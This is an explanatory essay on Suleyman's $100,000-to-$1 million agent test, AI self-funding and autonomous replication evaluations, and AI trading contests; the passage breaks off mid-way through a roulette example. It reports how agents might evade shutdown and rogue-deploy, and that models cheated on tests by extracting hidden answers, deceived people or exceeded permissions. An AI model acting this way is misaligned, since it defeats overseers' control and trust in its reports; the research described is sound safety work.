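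OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. At a 20% profit margin, it would make $10 billion a year and need ten years to reach $100 billion. In the two quarters to September, it had adjusted losses of $21 billion.

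## Suleyman's test: $100,000 into $1 million

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Modern Turing Test in which an AI agent has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. The $900,000 profit is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sum that reportedly defined AGI for OpenAI and Microsoft. The agent has to make the money, so nobody needs to estimate what it could have earned. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was running a start-up called Inflection AI when he published the idea. He now heads Microsoft's AI division.

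### The 2023 instruction

In his July 2023 article, Suleyman worded the instruction as "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", with an investment of $100,000. His book *The Coming Wave*, published that September, has almost the same sentence but names Amazon as the platform.

In an interview for Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), Suleyman described how an agent might do it. The agent would read what people like and dislike online and invent a product to suit them. Then it would find a manufacturer, perhaps in China, and negotiate the price and design. It would list the product on Amazon or a similar site, have the supplier send each order straight to the customer, and create marketing material. An earlier report, Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, specifies an original product idea, so an agent that resold somebody else's product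 would presumably fail, however much it made.

People still have a part in the test. In the article, a human approves various points, opens the bank account and signs the documents, while the AI does the work. In the interview, Suleyman allowed only a little intervention where the law requires it. The difference matters because an approver can also refuse. If an agent suggests ten products and a person rejects the nine bad ones, much of the judgement is that person's. A human proxy who only signs what the agent has chosen adds much less.

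"Make $1 million" is also ambiguous. Take the phone cases from earlier, which sell for $7 and cost $4 to buy and 50 cents to advertise. An agent that sold about 143,000 of them would take in $1 million from customers, but its profit would be only $357,000. To turn its starting $100,000 into $1 million in the bank, it would have to sell 360,000. Suleyman's later phrase, a "10X return on investment", fits the second reading.

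### Artificial capable intelligence

Suleyman uses the term "artificial capable intelligence", or ACI, for the kind of system that could pass his test. akos.ma's *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* quotes the book's definition of ACI as the point at which AI "can achieve complex goals and tasks with minimal oversight". Suleyman placed ACI between the AI of 2023, which mostly produced text and images on request, and AGI, which he expected at some unclear later date. He thought public debate focused so much on these two that it was missing the stage in between.

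Next Big Idea Club's *The Coming Wave*, a summary of the book, goes further and counts any AI that can make a million dollars on the internet on its own as an ACI. This makes the test a sufficient condition, which seems too strong. An agent might sell many kitchen gadgets and still be very bad at drawing up a hospital's rota, which is also a complex goal. Treating a pass as evidence of ACI is safer. The summary also leaves out the starting $100,000, so its version of the test has no return multiple.

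Suleyman expected that once an AI could pass the test, a company could connect it to its records and have it sell, hire, manufacture, plan and even lobby, with a small team of managers checking its work. He reasoned that most of the world's economic output involves screens in some way, and an AI can use a screen. He expected people to start feeling the effects of automation on jobs at this stage.

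His safety argument relies on the same generality. An agent that can pursue a commercial goal with little oversight could pursue other goals too, and his examples include winning elections, hacking into rivals' core systems and taking enemy territory. He expected nearly everyone to have access to such agents eventually, as happened with smartphones. But these tasks are very different from running a shop, which tests planning and negotiation. Breaking into a computer network takes technical skills that a shop may never require. An agent could have those skills and be unable to sell anything, so agents could become dangerous before any of them passes the test.

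Suleyman also wrote that there should be a conversation, and likely a pause, before such a system goes live. But running his test requires a live system that spends real money.

### From "on Amazon" to "legally"

The wording has changed several times since. In early 2024 Suleyman left out the sums. *3 tech pioneers on the biggest AI breakthroughs* (Fell, 2024) quotes him describing an AI that acts as an entrepreneur, project manager and inventor, and that makes and sells a new product at a profit. Any profit, however small, would meet that standard.

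Suleyman used the same sums again in a December 2025 podcast, where he asked whether an agent could "deliver a 10X return on investment", as quoted in Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*. The best-known version was a post on X, which Agarwal (2026) reported on 6 January 2026 in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* gives the post in full: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?"

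The word "legally" rules out illegal methods such as selling counterfeits, which the 2023 instruction did not. It still allows some things a customer might object to, such as charging a high price for a poor product. The other changes make the test easier. The post doesn't require a retail platform or a new product, and it sets no deadline, so an agent could trade shares, write software or buy land and wait. It also doesn't specify whether the $1 million must be cash. An agent that sold a tenth of its business to an investor for $100,000 could claim to have passed, because that price values the whole business at $1 million.

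In 2023 Suleyman had made clear that he did not mean trading. A science commentator's column on Today in the Markets quotes him as saying the test needs "multiple sub-goals, skills and points of engagement with the world", including product design, logistics and product liability. Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026) reports that he again described an AI that invents a product, builds a business and markets it in a Financial Times interview in February 2026. The January post was therefore probably shorthand for the original test, although an agent that made the $1 million by trading would pass the test as worded in the post but not as worded in the article.

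### How fast the money would have to grow

If an agent reinvests everything and its money grows at a steady rate *g* each month, it reaches ten times its starting sum after *n* months when

(1 + g)ⁿ = 10, so g = 10^(1/n) − 1

Suleyman never defined "a few months", and the rate depends heavily on the reading:

| Time allowed | Growth needed |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 115% a month |
| 6 months | 47% a month |
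| 12 months | 21% a month |
| About 24 years | 10% a year |

The last row is roughly what an investor could hope for from shares in good decades.

A shop grows in steps, with each round of buying and selling stock. The phone-case agent turned $500 into $750 in one round, a multiple of 1.5. Five such rounds would turn $100,000 into about $759,000, and a sixth would take it past $1.1 million. If each round took a month, from ordering the stock to selling the last case, the agent would just pass within six months. If the goods spent an extra two weeks at sea each time, it would need more than eight months.

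The agent would also need enough customers to raise sales from 20,000 cases in the first round to about 152,000 in the sixth, at the same price and with the same 50 cents of advertising per sale. In practice, later customers usually cost more to find.

Sending goods straight from the supplier helps with the first difficulty, because the customer's payment can cover the cost of the item, leaving the agent's own money for advertising. But it doesn't help with demand. At a profit of $2.50 a case before the platform's fees, the agent would have to sell 2,000 cases a day for six months to make $900,000.

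### Suleyman's forecasts

Suleyman has forecast a pass many times, and the dates vary more than one might expect:

| When he said it | What he expected | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2023 | A pass in about two years | Mid-2025 |
| September 2023 | A pass with a few minor human interventions within a year | September 2024 |
| September 2023 | A fully autonomous pass, probably in three to five years | 2026 to 2028 |
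| January 2024 | An AI that creates and runs its own business within five years | January 2029 |
| December 2025 | A pass in about two years | 2027 |
| February 2026 | A pass within the year | End of 2026 |

The first row combines Fortune's report with Suleyman's article, in which he wrote more cautiously that something like this "could be as little as two years away". The September 2023 forecasts come from *The Coming Wave* and are counted from its publication. The January 2024 forecast, which he made at the World Economic Forum in Davos, comes from Business Insider (2024). Fell reports a separate forecast by Suleyman that such systems would be cheap and perhaps open-source within a decade.

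Accounts of the December 2025 podcast differ. According to Raydata's *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), Suleyman expected agents to pass the test within two years. TeamDay's *Mustafa Suleiman on the Coming Age of AI Agents* quotes only the words "within view", a weaker claim.

The forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were wrong. In August 2025 Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with help from its staff. In January 2026 Suleyman called the test the next big milestone he was watching for, so he evidently didn't think anything had passed it. Metatrends argues that a chatbot called Truth Terminal had already passed, thanks to a gift of bitcoin and a cryptocurrency it promoted. The book's forecast of full autonomy between 2026 and 2028 may still be right.

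After he joined Microsoft, Suleyman was more cautious about reliability. The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed* reports that he expected AI to need two more generations of models and up to 100 times more computing power to act consistently. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). An employee who failed more than a quarter of such tasks would soon lose the job, though an agent that notices a mistake can often try again.

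Suleyman also expected science to be harder for AI than business. According to Raydata, he reasoned that a discovery requires new knowledge, whereas businesses have plenty of records for AI to learn from and people who can correct it. This now looks doubtful, at least in mathematics. AGI Society reports that OpenAI has announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it. In September 2026 it was still subject to independent scrutiny. A computer can check a proof step by step, which gives an AI fast and exact feedback. Feedback from running a shop is slower and less clear, since a bad month may be due to the product, the advertising or the weather.

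In his latest public forecast, Suleyman told a Fortune conference on 7 December 2026 that models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital tasks in knowledge work, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*. Lichtenberg notes that this is slightly less bold than his February forecast that most computer-based work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. The December forecast doesn't settle whether an agent will pass the $1 million test, because an agent could outperform people at most office tasks and still be unable to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

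In the February interview, Suleyman expected a pass within the year but thought that AI would need 12 to 18 months to do most of an ordinary professional's tasks. This order is surprising because few accountants could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. The forecasts are compatible if a single success counts as a pass, since one agent among thousands may succeed long before agents in general can do routine work reliably.

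### Would a person pass?

When the proposal first appeared, Hackaday (2023), a site for electronics hobbyists, objected that most people would fail the test. They surely would, and that would be a serious flaw in a test of intelligence. But Suleyman wrote that he wanted to know what the machine can do, not whether it is intelligent "as such". On that view, failing the test doesn't show that a machine or a person lacks intelligence.

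It would still help to know how often people succeed, but Suleyman's article gives no figure. Counts of sellers with a million dollars in sales would be a poor guide because they leave out everyone who started and gave up, and because they measure sales rather than profit.

The success rate for ordinary sellers is probably well below one in ten. Suppose an investor gives ten sellers $100,000 each. If one reaches $1 million and the other nine lose everything, the investor breaks even. If two succeed, the investor doubles the money in a few months. Opportunities that good attract more investors and sellers until competition makes them worse. A few very good sellers may do better and not need outside money. A commenter on Hackaday's article bet that if an easy tenfold investment existed, one of the humans along the way would steal it.

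The best comparison would be to give a group of experienced sellers the same sum and the same six months, and see how many passed.

### One success, and other objections

Hackaday also asked how often an AI would have to succeed, since people who have made a million dollars often sell the company and start another that fails. The answer depends on the number of attempts. Suppose an ordinary seller has a 1% chance of passing. If an organiser announces a single attempt in advance and the agent passes, that is fairly strong evidence that the agent is better than an ordinary seller. But if 100 people each set up an agent that is no better than an ordinary seller, there is about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one will pass, and the news will cover that one rather than the failures.

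Repeating the test would help a good deal. If an organiser ran 20 attempts with equally ordinary agents, the chance of two or more passes would be under 2%. The stakes would total $2 million, and the organiser might lose most of it, which is probably why the original test doesn't include repetition.

Hackaday's third objection was that a spreadsheet script could pass by picking mutual funds, given enough time. The 2023 version's limit of "a few months" rules this out, but nothing in the January 2026 post does.

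Other critics disliked the goal. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Co-Founder Wants the ‘New Turing Test’* asks whether the product would be any good or help anyone, and whether that would matter to a system told to make a million dollars. The commentator on Today in the Markets sees a tech culture that values profit above social usefulness, and suggests a target such as finding a new way to cut carbon emissions. Suleyman told the commentator that a million dollars is a "quick heuristic graspable in a split second". He told Marketplace that making money wasn't necessarily the goal, and that he wanted to use the dollar as a unit for measuring progress.

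This is a reasonable defence of the measurement. Anyone can check a bank balance, whereas it might take ten years to find out whether a new way of cutting emissions works, and experts would argue about how much of the reduction it caused. The commentator has a better argument about incentives. Developers tend to treat the industry's tests as targets, and a company that trained its agents to pass this one would be training them to maximise profit. A target of $1 million might encourage more of the lying and withheld refunds seen in Andon Labs' simulations, and the requirement to act "legally" would rule out only some of it.

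The commentator also worries that the warning would come too late, since people may be unable to do much by the time an agent passes. This is a fair complaint, because Suleyman meant the test as a warning. Organisers could partly address it by publishing the return multiple for every attempt. A rise from 0.8 to 1.5 to 3 over successive models would give some notice before one reached the 10 needed to pass.

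### What a pass or a failure would show

Passing the test under the 2023 instruction would be good evidence of planning. The agent has to pay a factory before it knows how many people will buy, and it has to keep enough cash to advertise the goods when they arrive. An agent that got through several rounds must have put most of the steps in the right order. In 2023 Suleyman said AI still lacked this ability, which developers call hierarchical planning, as well as a reliable memory. Under the January 2026 wording, an agent could pass by buying one asset that happened to rise tenfold, which takes almost no planning.

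Judgement is harder to establish. The entire profit could come from a single well-chosen product or from a fashion that nobody foresaw. The evidence would be more convincing if the same agent then chose a second product, in a different market, that also sold well. The organisers would also have to record what the human approver turned down.

A pass would show persistence more clearly, provided no one had to restart the agent or remind it of its goal. Over six months of trading, the agent would have to deal with late shipments, complaints and returned goods. An agent that stopped reading its messages in the third week would be unlikely to reach $1 million.

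A failure would be much less informative. An agent that turned $100,000 into $300,000 in six months would fail despite growing its money by about 20% a month, faster than most shops grow. Another might give up after two weeks and return $98,000. A third might plan carefully and choose well, but lose most of its stake because the platform suspended its account over a false complaint. To tell why each one failed, the organisers would need its orders, messages and cash forecasts.

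## Earning money as a sign that an AI could sustain itself

An AI agent can cover its own running costs without a tenfold return. If it earns $150 a day and spends $150 a day on computing, it ends the year with the sum it started with. That is a return multiple of 1, far short of the 10 that Suleyman's test requires. But nobody else would have paid to keep it running, and some AI safety researchers would find that more worrying than a large profit.

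The concern is that people could lose control of an agent that supports itself. Whoever pays for an ordinary agent's computing can stop it by cutting off the money, but an agent that earned enough to rent its own computers might be able to keep running even if its owner lost interest or wanted it to stop.

### Four agents and twelve tasks

METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, looked for early signs of this in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls this ability autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). An AI system has it to the extent that it can, without human help, make money ("for example through freelance work or cybercrime"), buy more computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan fails. The definition doesn't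 require the AI to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from its developer, because a person might leak or steal them first.

Copying makes a system's limits hard to establish. Evaluators can test what one agent does in an afternoon, but they can't easily test what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years, especially if the copies spend their income on faster computers or on training better successors.

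The team built four agents from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks. One task was to set up a Bitcoin wallet that was ready to send and receive payments. All four agents failed. The most successful created a wallet but got stuck working out how to access its credentials. Another task was to install GPT-J, an open-source language model, on a rented server, using an Amazon cloud account that the researchers supplied. One agent got partway and none finished.

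The agents did better on simpler tasks. All four found a password in a set of files, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. In total, the agents completed 9 of 48 runs.

None of the 12 tasks required an agent to earn money. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they considered easier than ARA, so an agent capable of ARA should have completed most or all of them. Failure was therefore good evidence that an agent couldn't support itself, and the researchers concluded that all four agents were far from doing so. Success would have shown much less, because an agent could complete the tasks without being able to earn an income.

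The researchers also warned that their results could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models. More than three years later, the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Wallets and rented computers

Later evaluators kept the wallet task. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) explains that evaluators use this task because self-replication depends on acquiring resources such as computing power. It also argues that the ability to use cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability. That seems too broad, because an agent can't buy anything with an empty wallet. But an agent can't easily open a bank account in its own name, so a wallet is one of the few ways it could hold money without a human proxy.

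Google DeepMind's researchers tested what they called self-proliferation, which includes acquiring the computing power to keep copies of an agent running. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives results on ten challenges for three Google models, Gemma 2 and two Gemini models. The Gemma 2 model failed the easiest challenge, setting up a Bitcoin wallet. None of the three completed any challenge from start to finish, although they managed between 36% and 56% of the smaller steps.

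Google's researchers also estimated how much information an expert would have to supply for a model to pass every challenge. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, needed about 11,000 bits, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra needed about 13,000. Organisers of business trials could measure human help in a similar way, because counting hours treats an hour of watching the agent the same as an hour of giving it answers.

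RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a group of 11 RepliBench tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. On the tasks about obtaining computing power, the best model reached 84%. Current models would presumably do better.

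The AI Security Institute cautions that these tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and that a model that passes them might not succeed outside the test. The tasks also test spending money more than earning it. An agent that can rent a server with the organisers' money may be unable to earn enough to keep renting it.

### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues treat independence as a matter of degree. Their "self-sovereign agent" is a system that can pay for its own operation, survive the loss of any one computer, and adapt to new conditions without continuing human involvement. They describe four levels on the way to it:

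| Level | What the agent can do | How far people can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Use software and carry out long tasks | A sponsor supplies its money and accounts and can simply switch it off |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services and cover its own costs | The company hosting it can shut it down, however much money it has |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies of itself on other computers and pass on its memory | Shutting down one copy isn't enough, but new rules or markets may defeat it |
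| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own strategies, tools and code | No single company or authority can easily stop it |

Income takes an agent only from Level 1 to Level 2. An agent that passed Suleyman's 2023 test might not reach even Level 2, because a person opens the bank account and the organisers may pay for the model. After making $900,000, it could still stop working if somebody cancelled its access.

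A self-funding agent could also remain tied to its owner. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet with the developer, or to hand over part of their surplus, because developers will want the profit. A developer who shares the wallet can limit the agent by withdrawing the money.

At Level 3, the number of copies becomes important. Qu and colleagues write the condition for persistence as

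λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies start working and λ_takedown is the rate at which other people shut copies down. If five copies start each week and hosting companies remove four, the group grows by one a week. If the agent can afford to start only three, the group eventually disappears.

### The break-even condition, term by term

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue covers its operating cost, E[R] ≥ C_op. Qu and colleagues divide the cost into five parts:

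C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Inference, the computing that a model does each time it produces an answer, is likely to be the largest part for an agent that works all day with an expensive model. In one trial, seven agents that tried to make as much money as they could used about $2,800 of inference in three days. That is $2,800 ÷ (7 × 3), or about $133 per agent per day. The other amounts in this example are invented:

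| Term | What it covers | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| C_inf | Model calls | $133 |
| C_tool | Outside software and paid services | $10 |
| C_cloud | Rented computers and storage | $5 |
| C_tx | Fees for making payments | $2 |
| C_retry | Waste from failed attempts | $0 |
| C_op | Total | $150 |

The last cost is zero because the $133 is assumed to include failed attempts, and counting them again would overstate the agent's cost.

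The phone-case agent makes $2.50 on each case after paying for stock and advertising, so it would have to sell 60 cases a day to cover these costs. If inference became ten times cheaper, the total would fall to about $30 a day, and 13 cases would be enough. Ten copies at the original cost would have to sell 600 cases a day between them, and they might well compete for the same customers.

Qu and colleagues cite two real figures that show how much an agent's finances depend on its model. One agent reportedly wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A different system, built on the cheap model MiniMax M2.5, reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some set-ups, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that income and running cost would have $32 left for everything else. With a running cost of $133 a day, it would lose more than $700 a week.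 But nobody has shown that the cheaper system could earn the $200, or that the blog's income would last.

Freelance work pays better. One paid project every four days, at the Remote Labor Index's average price of $600, would cover $150 a day if the agent could find the clients. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that agents struggled with such work, but they relied on the index's first results, and newer models have done far better.

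An agent can also meet the condition and still go broke, because E[R] is an average. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten chance each day of a sale worth $1,500 after the cost of stock. Its expected income is $150 a day, which exactly covers its running costs. If it starts with $1,500, it can pay for ten days without a sale, and there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that it sells nothing in that time. Qu and colleagues therefore include a reserve in their design.

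But software can reduce its costs in ways that a person can't. A shopkeeper has to eat in a bad month, while an agent could make one model call a day until business improved. Qu and colleagues use a similar point to answer critics who think self-funding is too difficult. They argue that an agent only has to make money in some narrow field or for part of the year.

Another objection is that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents from operating. Qu and colleagues reply that central control can make the agents rarer but can't eliminate them, and that even a few could matter, as early computer viruses did. They are probably right that some would remain, but stopping nine in ten would still be worthwhile.

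### Income from crime

Everything so far assumes that the agent earns its money honestly, but Kinniment and colleagues' definition includes cybercrime alongside freelance work. In 2024 METR judged that revenue was not a decisive barrier to an AI operating by itself, because the AI could also make money through crime. An AI might be able to make money by fraud even if no client would hire it.

METR also gave this threshold lower priority. If a capable system could get money somehow, testing whether it can earn money is a poor way to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. An AI can also do serious harm while a company still pays its bills, for instance by speeding up the development of much stronger AI before anyone knows how to control it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now concentrates on three subjects, none of which involves testing whether an AI can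 earn money: alignment (whether an AI's behaviour matches what people intend), control (whether it could get away with serious harm), and how much AI is accelerating AI research.

Qu and colleagues are more concerned about income, because an agent that keeps adjusting its methods to raise revenue may find that illegal work pays much better than legal work, even if its developer never intended this. They think good safety training would make this less likely but would not reliably prevent it. If they are right, a self-funding agent could become more dangerous over time even if the underlying model did not improve.

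### METR's assessments in 2025 and 2026

Although METR had given the question lower priority, it still listed "rogue replication" as one of its two main concerns when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Rogue replication means that an AI can get and keep the resources it needs to run independently of humans, and can avoid being shut down. METR thought this very unlikely for models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months, unless progress sped up sharply. The AI would have to work reliably while fraud investigators and the police tried to stop it, which is much harder than writing software in a test. Part of METR's evidence came from business trials, in which agents able to solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

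METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this with a much higher estimated threshold for autonomous replication, a time horizon of weeks.

By June 2026 the size of the gap had become difficult to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks, if it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure reliable. The higher one probably overstates how well the model could support itself, because cheating on a test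 doesn't earn money to pay for servers.

Meanwhile METR had begun to study a danger that doesn't depend on income. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which investigated whether the models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

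Agents inside an AI company might never need paying customers, because they could use computers the company already pays for. METR, whose assessment ended in March 2026, expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the following months.

### Why lawful profit is a poor warning

A test of lawful profit can therefore miss a dangerous system in several ways. The system might be bad at choosing products but good at fraud. It might run on computers that somebody else pays for, leaving its own costs so low that almost any income would cover them. A person who wanted it to do harm might pay its bills, or admirers might send it money, as happened with the chatbot Truth Terminal. A system that earned just enough to keep going would also fail Suleyman's test.

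Making a profit does not show that an agent is trying to escape. The agent in a business trial makes money because someone has told it to. Likewise, in 2023, Kinniment and colleagues told the simplest of their four agents that its ultimate goal was to gain and keep control of as many resources as possible. When an agent refused a task as unethical, they replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to the task and let the model continue from there. They wanted to know what the agents were able to do, not what they were inclined to do.

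Even a fully self-sovereign agent, as Qu and colleagues describe it, keeps the goals its developer gave it. An agent that went on selling phone cases for years after its developer forgot about it would be out of control in an important sense, but it would still be following its instructions.

Evidence about what agents are inclined to do has to come from elsewhere. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models attempting to copy themselves spontaneously. METR found in 2026 that agents working on hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, sometimes egregiously. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that behaves this way might well hide a bad month's results from its owner. That is a good reason to check its accounts, but hiding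 results would not be a sign that the agent was inclined to escape the owner's control.

The organisers of a business trial could learn something about control by telling a profitable agent to stop and hand back the money. A refusal would be alarming, but obedience would be harder to interpret because a model may behave well when it suspects a test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environments.

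## Trading contests and the chance of a tenfold gain by luck

In the test from Suleyman's January 2026 post, an agent only has to turn $100,000 into $1 million legally, so it could trade instead of opening a shop. Trading requires no suppliers or customers and can give a result within days. Several organisations have let AI models trade in public. The typical entrant has lost money, and even the gains are hard to attribute to skill.

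### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 Nof1, an American AI research company, gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade for 17 days without human help. The models traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. These contracts let a trader bet on a coin's price rising or falling without owning the coin. The models could choose among six coins, including bitcoin and dogecoin, and could borrow to make larger bets. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the limit was 20 times leverage, so a model could bet $20 for every $1 of its own money.

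According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received the same market figures (prices, trading volumes and technical indicators) and the state of its own account every two or three minutes, but no news. It replied with a coin, a direction, a quantity, leverage, an exit plan, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

In one trade, borrowing turned a rise of less than 3% in the price of bitcoin into an 18% gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5's account. On 19 October, the model had about $10,260 and bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20 times leverage. The position was worth about $67,000, of which the model put up about $3,350. The next day the price reached the model's target of $111,000 and the position closed automatically, for a profit of about $1,840 before fees.

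The final results, using Sina's percentages, were:

| Model | Return | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $5,470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | $3,734 |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $43,200. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the same balances for the top two but different ones for the rest, such as $5,799 for Claude. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports, as Sina does, that GPT-5 lost 63%.

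Around 27 October, a week before the final standings, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, according to the blog post *Zero alpha* (2025). The post compared the models with a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and about as often. Roughly 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model had done by then. At that rate, the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do as well is about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). The market then turned, and DeepSeek finished with 1.05 times its starting money.

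Nof1 had warned that early successes might be luck, and its own contest design made luck more important. In trial runs, the models traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains, so Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions and introduced leverage. Qwen won with 43 trades, while Gemini made 238. The ranking may partly reflect how readily each model placed a few large bets.

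Nof1 held a second contest, Season 1.5, in November and December 2025, in which eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology shares. Each model received $10,000 in each of four versions: a standard one, one with strict limits on losses, one that showed the models their rivals' results, and one with higher leverage. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the combined $320,000 shrank by about a third, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the version that showed rivals' results. It returned 12.1% across all four versions, so it averaged less than 5% in the other three. Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026.

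### Larger and longer trials

The research company DXRG ran a much larger contest, DX Terminal Pro, in February and March 2026. Users put real money into 3,505 accounts, and AI agents traded it for 21 days. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model, and their owners adjusted them with sliders for settings such as risk and trade size. They traded 12 memecoins, which are volatile joke cryptocurrencies. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report that the median return multiple was 0.492, meaning the typical account lost about half its money, and that only 16.2% of accounts made a profit.

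Fees explain part of this. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so buying a coin and selling it cost about 4.5%, and 15 round trips would halve an account even if prices never moved. Users as a group withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, a better result than the median user's, so some accounts, probably including large ones, must have done far better than the typical one.

DXRG's next system, which opened in June 2026, mostly uses simulated money at live prices. The researchers measured luck directly by running pairs of identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one agent lost $88 and the other made $21; in another, one made $9 and the other lost $75. The correlation between agents' rankings in one period and the next was only 0.018, so past success was almost no help in predicting future success.

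A better model might not have helped much. Barton and colleagues gave three models, including Claude Fable 5, the same 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although Fable 5 cost $203.61 to run and the cheapest model cost $8.25.

The most careful comparison is a November 2026 simulation, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang 2026), which gave each agent $100,000 to invest in 56 large American companies, without borrowing. The agents traded through three periods: January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. In 2026 the six models averaged between −0.6% and 8.1%, while an S&P 500 index fund gained 12.1%. Two runs of the same model differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, and the best and worst models differed by only 8.7 points. Wang tested small and mid-size models, so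 the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

### Why luck gives at most one chance in ten

Suppose every bet an agent makes is fair, so on average it neither gains nor loses. It can't lose more than it has, and it stops if it reaches $1 million. Let P be the chance that it reaches $1 million before it runs out of money or time.

Its average final balance is then at least P × $1,000,000, because in all other cases it ends with zero or more. But fair bets leave the average where it started, at $100,000, whatever the agent stakes and whichever bets it chooses. So

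P × $1,000,000 ≤ $100,000, and therefore P ≤ 1/10.

No pattern of stakes can beat this 10% limit. An agent can reach it with a single fair bet that pays ten times the stake one time in ten. An agent that sometimes finishes short of $1 million with money left, such as $40,000, passes less than 10% of the time, because it could have bet that money to improve its chance.

The same reasoning applies to games that aren't fair. If an agent multiplies its money by m on average, its chance of a tenfold return is at most m/10. An agent whose skill earns it an average gain of 20% during the test would pass at most 12% of the time, which is hardly distinguishable from luck. An agent that passed half the time would have to multiply its money by at least 5 on average.

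With leverage, a lucky agent might pass the test within a month. If it stakes its whole account on Bitcoin at 20 times leverage, a 5% rise in the price doubles its money and a 5% fall wipes it out. Four such rises in a row, with the whole account staked each time, would turn $100,000 into $1.6 million, and Bitcoin can easily move 5% in a few days.

### Bold play at the roulette table

A casino offers slightly worse odds than a fair game. On a roulette wheel with a single zero, 18 of the 37 numbers are red, so a bet on red wins 48.6% of the time and pays the gambler an amount equal to the stake. "Bold play" means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Starting from $100,000, it works like this:

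1. The gambler stakes everything three times. Three wins in a row, which happen 11.5% of the time, bring the total to $800,000. A single loss ends the attempt.
2. At $800,000, the gambler stakes only $200,000, because a win is then enough to reach $1 million. A loss leaves $600,000.
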